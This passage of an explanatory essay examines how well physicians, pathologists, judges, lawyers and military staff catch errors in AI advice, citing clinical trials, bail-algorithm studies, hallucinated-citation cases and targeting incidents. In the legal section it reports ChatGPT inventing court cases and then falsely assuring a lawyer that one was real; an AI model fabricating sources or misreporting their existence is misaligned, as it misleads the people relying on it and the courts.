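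*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) used the two rates to study 46 physicians working in dermatology in 21 countries. Their assistant, CORA, looked up passages in guidelines and a textbook, then answered with citations. It ran on Llama-4 Scout, an open-weight Meta model that was well behind the best available when the study took place in mid-2026. The researchers chose it because a clinic could run it on its own computers without sending patient data elsewhere.

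Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first alone. They then saw CORA's answer, judged whether each cited passage supported it, and could change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and 37 of the 46 physicians improved. The table breaks down their 736 decisions. Its first and last rows are calculated from the study's totals.

| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Right in the end |
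|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |

When the physicians were initially wrong and the AI was right, they switched to the AI's answer in 110 of 171 cases (RAIR, 64.3%). When they were initially right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer in 31 of 48 cases (RSR, 64.6%). This makes *D* about 0.29, so the physicians could tell good advice from bad to some extent, but not very well.

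CORA helped overall mainly because it was right in 87.5% of the decisions, a score the physicians could have matched by copying its answers. Their accuracy rose from 73% to 90% when CORA was right and fell from 52% to 34% when it was wrong. They never found the right answer when they and CORA had both been wrong.

### When a citation seems to support a wrong answer

The physicians were much more likely to change their answers when they thought CORA's citations supported its answer. They switched to a correct answer from CORA in 93 of 121 cases when they thought at least one passage supported it, but in only 17 of 50 when they thought none did. When CORA was wrong and they had started with the right answer, they kept it in just 8 of 23 cases if a passage seemed to support CORA's answer, compared with 23 of 25 if none did.

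When a citation seemed to fit, physicians switched to 77% of CORA's right answers but also gave up their own right answer in 65% of the cases where CORA was wrong. That gives a *D* of only about 0.12, which means they could barely tell good advice from bad.

It was reasonable to pay attention to the citations. CORA was right on 93% of the questions where most physicians saw support for its answer, compared with 66% of the others. But a passage can discuss the right disease and drug without containing the fact needed to answer the question. To notice that the fact is missing, a physician has to know what evidence the answer requires, which takes much of the knowledge needed to answer the question unaided.

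The most striking figure is based on only 23 decisions, so the true share could be anywhere from about 17% to 53%. The physicians also rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer. Those who already found the answer convincing might have judged its citations more generously, in which case the citations would not fully explain why they were persuaded. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest an experiment that pairs right and wrong answers with good, irrelevant or contradictory citations.

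### A pathology trial with little harm

A trial in lung pathology seems much more reassuring. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), Guo, Zhang and colleagues tested PulmoFoundation, a model that classifies tissue from microscope slides. Eight pathologists each diagnosed 658 cases with and without the model, four weeks apart, which gave 5,264 pairs of readings. Half of the pathologists had more than five years' experience in the specialty.

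The eight pathologists' accuracy rose from 83.2% to 91.7% with the AI. All of them improved, the junior ones by 12.5 percentage points and the senior ones by 4.4. This supports the idea that assistance narrows gaps in routine work. The narrowing isn't the statistical illusion that Yu and colleagues described, because the researchers grouped the pathologists by experience and not by their unaided scores.

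The AI was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 assisted readings, or 2.3%. The pathologist's final diagnosis matched the wrong prediction in 93 of these and was correct in 26. But in 81 of the 93, the same pathologist had also been wrong without AI. Only 12 readings, or 0.2% of the total, went from right to wrong because a pathologist adopted a wrong prediction. In 477 readings, a pathologist who had been wrong without AI was right with it.

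Harm was rare mostly because the AI was rarely wrong and because the pathologists tended to get the same cases wrong anyway, so its rarity doesn't show that they were good at resisting wrong advice. In 12 readings, they had been right without AI and then adopted its mistake. They kept a right answer against a wrong prediction in at most 26 readings, so their RSR was at most 26 out of 38, or 68%, which is close to the 65% that Chanda and colleagues found.

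The 120 readings behind this estimate probably come from only 15 cases, because all eight pathologists read every case. A slightly different selection of cases could have changed the result a lot.

The four-week gap also makes the comparison less exact. Pathologists don't always give the same diagnosis twice, and in 20 of the 32 readings that went from right to wrong, they hadn't adopted a wrong prediction. The 2026 ear study had a similar problem, even though its clinicians gave both answers in the same study, with the AI's answer in between. Of the 46 right diagnoses they abandoned, 33 had matched the AI's answer. Some of the improvements in both studies may also have had little to do with the AI.

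### Why the results differ

The experiments differ most in how often the AI was wrong.

| Experiment | Cases with wrong advice | Source of the errors | When doctors gave an unaided answer to the same case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 30% | Planted | Never |
| Jabbour and colleagues | 50% of cases with AI | Deliberately biased model | Never |
| Trial in Pakistan | 50% in the flawed-advice group | Planted | Never |
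| Chen's team | 47% | The AI's own, in a selected set of cases | Six weeks earlier |
| Chanda and colleagues | 12.5% | The AI's own | Just before seeing the advice |
| Guo and colleagues | 2.3% | The AI's own | Four weeks earlier or later |

A high error rate in an experiment makes the total harm look large. If wrong advice lowers scores by 28 points, as it may have in Pakistan, then advice that is wrong in half of all cases lowers the average by 14 points. Advice that is wrong in 2% of cases lowers it by about 0.6, which the benefits of good advice could easily outweigh. People also tend to watch a system more closely when it fails often. Experiments with many errors may therefore exaggerate the total harm but overstate how well doctors would catch any single error in a hospital.

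The same model's error rate can also vary between tasks. In a separate study of consecutive patients, PulmoFoundation wrongly predicted that cancer had spread to the lymph nodes in 95 of 300 patients whose nodes were clear. The trial with pathologists didn't include that task, so we can't infer from its low rate of harm what would happen if they used the model for it.

Natural AI errors often fall on cases that are hard for everyone. Without AI, the pathologists in the lung trial were wrong in at least two-thirds of the readings where the model was wrong, compared with 17% of all readings. Chanda's physicians were wrong at first in 48% of the decisions where CORA was wrong and 27% of those where it was right. A researcher, however, can plant an error in a case that most doctors would get right, where it is more likely to do harm.

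For this reason, planted errors probably exaggerate how often advice turns a right answer into a wrong one. When the AI makes a natural error that the doctor would also have made, it does no extra harm, but the doctor's check adds no safety either. Only someone with more skill than the usual doctor, or with different strengths from the AI, could catch those errors.

The overlap isn't always this large. Chen's readers, working alone, found most of the cancers that the commercial product missed. They had the skill to find these cancers but failed to use it when the AI was running.

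Asking doctors to commit to an answer first might prevent some of this, but Chanda's physicians did so and still abandoned 17 of their 48 right answers. In the GPT-4 trial by Everett and colleagues, going first made no significant difference to doctors' overall scores, although the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 10 points or more. The researchers also didn't vary whether the advice was right, so the scores can't show which order helps doctors resist bad advice.

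Recording a judgment before seeing the AI's output may matter more when the AI misses something than when it suggests something false. A radiologist who has already circled a tumour that the AI missed has to decide whether to erase the circle, while one who starts with the AI's unmarked mammogram has no disagreement to think about.

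## Do judges and lawyers correct what the software gives them?

Judges often override risk scores, but in the most detailed study of their overrides, nine in ten judges did worse than the algorithm would have done. Lawyers who get into trouble with generative AI have usually cited invented court cases in their filings without looking them up. This mistake is easier to avoid, because anyone with a legal database can find out in a minute or two that a case doesn't exist, while a judge may have no way to recognise a misleading risk score.

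### Mistakes that a court never sees

A pretrial risk score predicts how people with similar records behave if released, so one person's new arrest doesn't show that the score was wrong. Judges also see only one kind of mistake, because their own decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. The court usually finds out if a released person commits a crime, but nobody finds out if a jailed person would have come to every hearing and stayed out of trouble. This probably makes judges more cautious about releasing people.

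The same problem makes judges hard to study. When a judge jails someone an algorithm would have released, researchers need to know what would have happened if that person had gone free in order to compare the two decisions.

### Kentucky and Virginia

A 2011 law in Kentucky required judges to consider a risk assessment when they set bail. Megan Stevenson, a legal scholar and economist, found in a 2018 study that judges changed how they set bail but released only slightly more people, and that they drifted back towards their old habits.

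Albright (2023) used a natural experiment in which bail judges got an algorithm's recommendation in some cases but not in others. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that adding a recommendation changed judges' decisions even when the prediction behind it stayed the same. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation made lenient bail 30% to 40% more common. Albright suggests that judges who follow the recommendation get less of the blame if a person they release commits a crime.

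Judges differed in how closely they followed the recommendations, and this widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores. This can happen even if each judge treats Black and white defendants alike, for example if the judges who follow lenient recommendations work mostly in places where most defendants are white.

*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) examines a risk score that Virginia judges use at sentencing. The state introduced it in the early 2000s to keep low-risk people convicted of nonviolent felonies out of prison and jail. People who scored just low enough to be recommended for an alternative were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up than people just above the cut-off, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The score therefore influenced judges, but they followed fewer than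 half of these recommendations. Total incarceration didn't change, and there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges also seemed to use the score less over time.

Many of the overrides had an obvious reason. Young people reoffend more, so they get high scores, but courts have traditionally treated youth as a reason for leniency. After courts began using the score, young defendants became 4 percentage points more likely to go to prison or jail relative to older ones. If judges had followed every recommendation, the increase would have been 15 points. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude in the published version of the study that strictly following the recommendations would have reduced incarceration overall but led to longer sentences for the young.

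These overrides are mistakes only if the sole aim is to prevent crime. A judge who thinks a 19-year-old is less to blame than a 40-year-old can agree with the risk estimate and still reject the recommendation. Other overrides are harder to defend. Judges were more often lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards Black defendants with the same scores. Racial gaps in sentencing also grew in the courts where the score had the most influence.

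It is also hard to tell from a judge's decision how much the score mattered. Garrett and Monahan found in *Judging Risk* that Virginia judges varied a lot in their use of risk assessment and disagreed about its value. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), based on interviews with judges in four large US criminal courts, found that the judges cited scores selectively to justify punitive decisions. A judge who agrees with the software may have decided before looking at the score.

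### Sixty-two judges in one city

Bail is a better test of judges' predictions than sentencing, because the law often gives bail judges a narrower aim. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) uses data on 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city between 2016 and 2020. Bail judges there are supposed to release most people while minimizing missed court dates and new arrests. The algorithm, a simple points system developed for the city, recommended detention only for people with the highest score for new arrests, about 16% of cases.

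Judges overrode 18% of the recommendations. They detained about 12% of the people the algorithm would have released, and released more than half of those it would have detained.

Some judges are more lenient than others, which isn't a matter of skill, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For example, they compared a judge who released 90% of defendants with a policy of releasing the 90% with the lowest scores. If the judge had overridden the algorithm only to be more lenient, both would have had the same rate of defendant misconduct. The judge could have a lower rate only by releasing people who were less likely to commit misconduct.

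The researchers still had to estimate what the detained people would have done if released. They could do this because the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so each judge saw a similar mix of people. Some judges released nearly everyone in a given range of scores, and their results approximate what would happen if everyone in that range were released. The researchers drew a line through the judges' results and extended it to a release rate of 100%.

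By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, misconduct among the people they released was 2.4 percentage points (about 15%) higher than under the algorithm. The results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates or only new arrests, or weighted each offence by its cost to society. When they extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge's release rate and allowed for any outcome beyond it, at least 87% of judges still did worse.

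Angelova and colleagues also estimate that 69% of the judges did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random. This finding is much less certain. Judges released about 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those missed court or were arrested again. The researchers estimate that the rate would have been 14.7% if everyone had been released, which implies a rate of only about 9% for the people who were detained. That gap would be surprising, given how many of the detained people had the highest risk scores. The 14.7% estimate could also be off by two points in either direction, and if it is two points too low, the detained people were the riskier group.

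### What the better judges did differently

About 10% of the judges did better than the algorithm, and this doesn't seem to have been luck. Judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after adjustment for noise.

It is hard to say exactly which judges belong to this minority. For their comparisons, the researchers counted a judge as "high-skill" if they estimated more than about a one-in-ten chance that the judge beat the algorithm. That threshold is low, so some of these judges may be no better than the algorithm, although the group as a whole was better.

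The high-skill judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others. They didn't have noticeably more experience, and they weren't more likely to have a law degree or belong to a particular party. They also used the facts behind the risk score in much the same way. The only clear difference in background was that former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group.

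The judges differed in how they used information that the algorithm ignored, such as homelessness, the details of the charge and warnings from court staff. This information came from a written report rather than from watching the defendant, because judges usually decided from the report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes. Less skilled judges were more likely to detain people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, though neither fact predicted misconduct well. They were also more likely to release people with warnings on file, though the warnings did predict misconduct.

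Less skilled judges also seem to have overreacted to bad news. After they heard the case of someone arrested for a killing or another serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. High-skill judges didn't change their behaviour, although the difference between the groups falls just short of statistical significance.

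In a survey of 28 of the judges, the high-skill ones reported giving more weight to mental health, drug problems and money, and less to race. The high-skill judges were also about 10 points less likely to require money bail, 13 points more likely to order supervision and 9 points more likely to order drug or alcohol treatment. If supervision and treatment keep people out of trouble, some of these judges' success may come from managing releases well rather than from predicting behaviour.

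None of this explains much of the gap. Misconduct was 1.5 percentage points lower under the high-skill judges than under the algorithm. The researchers modeled these judges' decisions using everything they could code from the reports, but the model accounted for only about 0.1 of those 1.5 points. A few judges apparently know something useful that nobody can yet describe well enough to add to the algorithm or teach to the other judges.

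Getting judges to follow the software more often may not help much either. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election were much more likely just before the vote to follow recommendations to detain. The judges went back to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed.

### A randomized trial in Wisconsin

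In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly chose the cases in which the judge would see the scores and recommendation from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). Imai and colleagues first analyzed the trial in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) and described it as the first field experiment of its kind. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2025), Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues used interim data from 1,891 first arrests to compare decisions by the judge alone, the judge with the PSA, and the PSA alone.

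The judge could release someone on a signature, with no money to pay, or set cash bail. People who pay their bail still go free, so cash bail isn't the same as detention.

| PSA recommendation and judge's decision | Judge didn't see the recommendation (943 cases) | Judge saw it (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose release on a signature | 510 | 543 |
| PSA recommended cash bail, judge chose a signature | 195 | 162 |
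| PSA recommended a signature, judge set cash bail | 89 | 70 |
| Both chose cash bail | 149 | 173 |

Seeing the PSA's recommendation reduced the judge's disagreement with it from 30.1% of cases to 24.5%. But the judge still rejected nearly half of the recommendations for cash bail. The judge set cash bail in about a quarter of cases with or without the PSA, which recommended it in more than a third. The judges in the mid-Atlantic city also departed from their algorithm, releasing more than half of the people it would have detained.

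The design gets around part of the selective labels problem. Nobody knows how many people who got cash bail would have avoided a new arrest without it. But because the researchers assigned cases at random, both groups should contain about the same share of people who would avoid a new arrest if released. Suppose that, in every 100 cases, the judge releases 52 such people without the PSA and 55 with it. The judge must then have set needless bail for about three fewer people with the PSA. Researchers can directly count the other kind of mistake, releasing someone who is then arrested again.

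Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the PSA made no significant difference to the judge's mistakes of either kind. They also found no sign that it helped the judge choose better cases for overrides.

The PSA alone did worse than the judge, mainly because it would have set more needless cash bail. No court tried this policy, but the result is still fairly solid because, when the PSA recommended cash bail and the judge released the person anyway, the researchers could see whether a new arrest followed. They had to allow for unknown outcomes only in the less common cases where the judge was stricter than the PSA.

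Whether the judge alone or the PSA is preferable depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. The judge alone was preferable if needless cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release that leads to a new arrest. At lower ratios the data didn't show which was better, and the PSA wasn't shown to be preferable at any ratio between 0.01 and 100. An earlier version of the paper, by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), repeats the analysis for new violent arrests. In that analysis the judge was preferable from a ratio of 0.35 upward, presumably because such arrests followed only about 5% of cases, so strict recommendations were mostly needless.

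The researchers also asked Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, to decide the same cases from the PSA's inputs. It, too, was harsher than the judge. A current model might do better, but it would have the same few facts about each person.

An algorithm beat most judges in Angelova and colleagues' study, but the PSA did worse than the judge in the Wisconsin trial. The studies involved different courts and tools, and they also tested different things. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, so they compared only how well judges and the algorithm ranked people by risk. The Wisconsin trial tested the PSA's actual recommendations, which also depend on how much risk is enough for cash bail. An algorithm can rank people better than a judge does and still give worse recommendations if its cut-off is too strict.

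The mid-Atlantic study supports using the algorithm's ranking in place of most judges' overrides, which is some evidence for the view that people should stop checking what machines do better. But someone would still have to choose the cut-off, which is a value judgment.

The trial results are interim and cover about 40% of the enrolled cases, but they fit the wider literature. Dyevre (2026) reviewed the evidence in *Man and Machine* and concluded that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

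### How invented cases get into court

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting what text is likely to come next. It has learned from many legal documents what a citation looks like: two names, a volume number, an abbreviation, a page and a year. If a lawyer asks for a case that supports an argument, the model can produce a correctly formatted citation with a plausible summary, whether or not the case exists.

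Research tools that look up legal sources before answering reduce this risk but don't remove it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, which found that such tools hallucinated in 17% to 33% of answers. The tools tested date from 2024, and the figure includes answers that cited a real source for a claim the source didn't support.

*Mata v. Avianca* drew wide attention to lawyers' failure to catch AI errors. A passenger sued the airline Avianca over an injury on a flight, and his lawyers filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. The airline's lawyers couldn't find the cases. One of the passenger's lawyers had already tried to check whether a case was real, but he did so by asking ChatGPT, which answered yes. In June 2023 a federal judge in New York fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

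In June 2025 the High Court in London dealt with two such cases together. In *Ayinde v Haringey*, a barrister for a homeless man had cited five cases that didn't exist. In the other, a solicitor had relied on his client's AI research without checking it, and 18 of the 45 cases cited were invented. The court warned that lawyers who put false material before it could face contempt proceedings or, at worst, a criminal investigation.

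Judges have made similar mistakes. In July 2025 two US federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew orders that contained serious errors such as made-up quotations. They later told a Senate committee chairman that an intern had used ChatGPT in one case and a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, in the other. Both drafts had gone out without the usual review.

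In *Mata*, *Ayinde* and both withdrawn orders, other lawyers in the case noticed the errors. Litigation has an advantage over medicine here, because the other side has a strong reason to look for mistakes. But no opponent is looking for mistakes when a lawyer drafts a contract or advises a client in private, and in litigation an opponent who can't afford a lawyer may not know how to check.

### A real case that doesn't fit

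Checking whether a case exists requires very little legal skill. A careful assistant could do it by typing the citation into a database, so the lawyers in these cases failed because they were not diligent.

It is much harder to tell whether a real case supports the argument. Suppose a tenant who rents a shop wants to stop paying rent because the heating has failed, and the software cites a real decision that let a tenant do this. The lawyer has to notice that the decision was about a flat and know whether the same rule applies to shops. The quoted sentence may also be a passing remark that doesn't bind later courts, or a higher court may have since overruled the decision. Anyone can confirm that the quotation is accurate, but spotting these problems takes legal training.

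A real citation can make a wrong answer more persuasive, as it seemed to for the physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues. Nobody seems to have run the same experiment with lawyers, but a busy lawyer who has confirmed that all 20 cases in a brief exist could easily feel that the checking is done.

### Counting the cases that courts catch

Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and researcher in Paris, keeps a public list, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of court decisions about AI-generated false material, usually fake citations. It records the court, the party, the tool and any penalty. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), the list had about 712 decisions at the end of December 2025, about 90% of them from that year. Vaquill (2026), a legal software company, reports that the list had roughly tripled to 2,184 by October 10, 2026,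 with 1,492 from the United States.

The list shows that the problem is widespread and that fines and publicity haven't stopped it. It can't be used to work out how common fake citations are, because an invented case is listed only if someone notices it, a court writes about it and Charlotin hears of the decision. beSpacific's *AI Hallucination Cases* quotes the list's own page, which states that the list doesn't cover the "necessarily wider" universe of fake citations. An analysis for Stanford CIS, a law school centre, mentions a lawyer whom judges had questioned in court about invented material in a brief, but whose case stayed out of the sample because there was no written decision yet.

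The count also lacks a denominator, so it could triple because lawyers became more careless, because three times as many people used AI for legal work, or because judges and opponents started looking for fake cases. It also includes people who represent themselves, so it isn't a measure of lawyers' conduct. The Stanford analysis left them out for that reason.

The list probably undercounts misread cases more than other errors. A lawyer who stretches a real decision too far looks much like any other lawyer with a weak argument, so a judge may reject the argument without asking whether it came from software.

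### The duty to check, and what it costs

In July 2024, the American Bar Association (ABA), the main US lawyers' organisation, explained in Formal Opinion 512 how existing professional duties apply to generative AI. Lawyers don't have to be experts in the technology, but they need a reasonable understanding of what their tools can and can't do. They must independently check a tool's output before relying on it, and the appropriate amount of checking depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer might check a summary of a contract less closely after testing the tool on similar contracts, but would have to check a court filing for false or misleading citations.

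Some courts have written the duty to check citations into their rules. UNC Law Library describes a 2026 change in one US state that requires filings to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". The requirement that authorities exist is easy to comply with and enforce, but "accurately cited" is less clear. A lawyer could take it to mean that the names and page numbers are right, or that the case supports the argument.

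Checking citations can take longer than the time the software saves, especially if the lawyer reads each case instead of only confirming that it exists. In the Minnesota experiment, GPT-4 saved law students about 39 minutes on a complaint. Suppose a brief cites 20 cases. Confirming that they exist, at two minutes each, would take 40 minutes and use up a saving of that size. Reading them, at 15 minutes each, would take five hours.

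But a lawyer working without AI would have had to read those cases too. Normally a lawyer finds a case, reads it and then decides whether to cite it. AI can supply the citation and the sentence that relies on it before anyone has read the case, so the reading now looks like an extra task at the end. If reading the cases uses up the time a lawyer saved with AI, most of that time was saved by skipping the reading.

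The ABA's opinion allows a lawyer who charges by the hour to bill for the time spent instructing the tool and reviewing the draft, but not for the hours the tool saved. Software can take over the simplest part of the review, which is confirming that a case exists. Charlotin has built an automatic reference checker, and if tools like it become routine, this step should take almost no time. A lawyer would still have to read the case to know whether to rely on it.

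## Can military staff judge a recommended target in the time they have?

Military staff can often judge a recommended target in the time available if they have the right information and a quick look is enough to settle the matter. In one experiment, West Point cadets had a few seconds to identify each aircraft, and they seldom followed an AI's wrong advice. The best-documented failure of the 2026 war with Iran involved outdated information. US missiles hit a school that American intelligence still listed as part of a naval base, years after satellite images had shown a playground there. Someone would have had to check the images to catch the error, but recognising a playground takes little skill.

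### From a database to a strike

US forces separate deliberate targets, which staff plan in advance, from dynamic ones, such as a missile launcher that turns up on a road during the fighting. A deliberate target goes through roughly these steps:

1. Analysts describe a site from images and other intelligence, and nominate it for a target list.
2. Other analysts check the intelligence, while lawyers and planners check whether an attack would be lawful and useful.
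3. Planners choose a weapon and estimate the danger to civilians.
4. A commander approves the strike.
5. Afterwards, analysts assess what it hit.

US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, keeps a list of targets in Iran that the US has built up over decades. According to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reviewers look at each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. A dynamic target may go through the same steps in minutes.

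The Maven Smart System can help with most of these steps. It labels objects in live video and brings together what different agencies know about a site. In the Iran war, it combined hundreds of intelligence sources to identify and rank targets. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026), by a US Air Force officer, describes Anthropic's language model Claude as a reasoning layer added to the system. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) reports that Maven also helped staff choose weapons.

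Pentagon officials stress that Maven doesn't select or remove targets by itself and that commanders decide on strikes, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*. But an officer who works down a ranked list will spend time on the targets at the top, so the software can still influence which targets commanders strike.

### Twenty people instead of two thousand

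Most of the evidence for Maven's efficiency comes from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which developed its methods in a series of exercises. With about 20 people, the corps reportedly matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) takes this comparison from a 2024 study by Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University.

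Much of the time saved probably comes from work that needs little judgment, such as copying coordinates between systems. Faster transmission can also save lives. The head of Air Force Special Operations Command said that AI had cut the time to get a threat warning to an aircraft's crew from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds.

The comparison is less informative about how well 20 people can check targets. If 20 people each spent a 12-hour shift only on review, they would have 240 hours of review time a day. At the war's average of about 340 targets a day, that would allow 42 minutes for each. On the first day, when US forces struck more than 1,000 targets, it would have allowed about 14 minutes, while 2,000 reviewers would have had about 24 hours of review time for each target. These aren't estimates of what happened, because Central Command had more than one small cell and its staff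 had prepared many targets before the war. But they show that a smaller staff and a longer target list both reduce the time for each check.

Commanders could use the hours that software saves to check targets more carefully or to strike more of them. Steven Feldstein, a former US State Department official, says in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) that militaries currently use these systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible. He thinks operators have far too little time to review the intelligence and that this will lead to mistakes. He also accuses leaders of confusing the pace of strikes with progress towards victory. The war continued even though Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, had reportedly told Washington by July that the target list was nearly exhausted.

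A small staff also depends more on the software's accuracy. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data published in 2024 showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Maven has changed a lot since then, so these figures are out of date. But if the software still does much worse in snow than in clear weather, an analyst needs to know that before deciding how long to look at each label.

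### What the rules require

The laws of war don't set a minimum review time. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also call off the attack if it becomes clear that the target isn't military. The United States never ratified the treaty but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. States generally understand "feasible" to mean practically possible given the circumstances, including humanitarian and military considerations.

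This standard demands more checking for a fixed building than for a launcher that may drive away in five minutes, because the building will still be there tomorrow. Commanders may have a real military reason to hit hundreds of sites at once in an opening attack, before the enemy can react. But they also choose how many sites to include, so planning more strikes than their staff can check doesn't seem to excuse them from checking.

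Software could arguably make the duty more demanding. If a program can compare a target's coordinates with a public map in a second, that comparison is feasible for every target, even on the first day of a war.

The main US rule on human judgment is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems. The January 2023 version, which Kahn and colleagues still cited in May 2026, requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be designed to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't specify how much time that judgment should take. It is also a rule about weapons, and how far it covers a planning platform like Maven is debatable. If an officer approves coordinates and a missile flies to them, a person has chosen the target, even if that person knew very little about it.

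### A false missile and a misread airliner

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both crew members. The Patriot's software had classified the jet as a missile heading for the battery. According to the British military's accident summary, the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and their training had focused on recognising general threats rather than false alarms. In April, another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later concluded that the Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

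An operator could have had good reason to doubt a missile warning without knowing the software's code. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions in the campaign, while Patriots engaged only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. If each mission had passed a Patriot radar once, and the software had mistaken one aircraft in 1,000 for a missile, it would have reported about 41 aircraft as missiles. Most of its missile warnings would then have been wrong, even though it classified 99.9% of aircraft correctly. Operators can apply this reasoning within a minute, but only if someone has taught them beforehand how common each kind of object is.

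In July 1988, the crew of the US cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner despite having correct data about it. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when the airliner took off nearby. The ship's Aegis combat system recorded a climbing aircraft that was transmitting a civilian code, but members of the crew reported a fighter descending towards the ship. The captain gave the order to fire about seven minutes after the airliner took off, and all 290 people on the airliner were killed.

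Kahn and colleagues use the *Vincennes* to illustrate the harm algorithm aversion can do. The term fits only loosely, because the crew seem to have misread or misreported the data under stress rather than distrusted the computer. Still, crews need more than advice to be sceptical of their systems. That advice might have saved the Tornado, but the crew of the *Vincennes* would have done better to believe their system.

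### The dispute over Lavender

The best-known dispute about review time is over Israel's use in Gaza of Lavender, a system that helped its military identify suspected members of armed groups. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* reported, from interviews with intelligence officers, that reviewers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a person Lavender had marked, mostly to confirm that the target was male. The officers also said the military knew that Lavender was wrong in about 10% of cases.

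The Israeli military replied that Lavender is a database for cross-checking intelligence and that analysts must examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues, citing a later *Washington Post* investigation, think the report that officers had only seconds was probably incorrect. They attribute how Israel used Lavender to the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept. Outsiders can't determine how long the reviews took without records of them, and practice may have differed between units and from month to month.

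The explanation about confidence levels implies that the important decision comes before the review, when commanders set the score at which someone is listed as a likely fighter. If they lower it, the list gets longer and includes more people who aren't fighters. A reviewer who only confirms that the target is a man can't remove any of the men Lavender has wrongly marked, whether the check takes 20 seconds or an hour. To remove them, the reviewer would need separate evidence about each person and time to read it.

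### Cadets and civilians identify aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, measured how people respond to this kind of advice. In 2022 they asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to judge whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own side or the enemy. People with the least background in AI leaned slightly towards algorithm aversion. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, so a little familiarity may be riskier than none. The bias levelled off among those who knew the most.

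Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. Participants learned to tell the aircraft apart by wing taper, wingtip shape and tail shape. After five practice rounds with feedback, they classified ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each and some features partly or fully hidden. In most rounds they then got a recommendation from what the researchers described as either an AI or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the recommendation was right.

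The comparison group was 702 people from the earlier experiment who were aged 25 or younger and had attended university. The results cover AI advice in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to find the right answer on their own.

| | West Point cadets | Matched public sample |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice, share of all these trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
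| Counted as rejecting correct advice, share of all these trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Aircraft identified correctly in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Women | 28% | 57% |
| Education in science or engineering | 59% | 36% |
| Year of the survey | 2025 | 2022 |
| Countries | 1 | 9 |

The cadets were less than half as likely to follow wrong advice. The 3.9% understates how often wrong advice misled them, because the advice was right in about half of the trials. The second row gives the better figure, which is adjusted for differences such as sex and practice accuracy.

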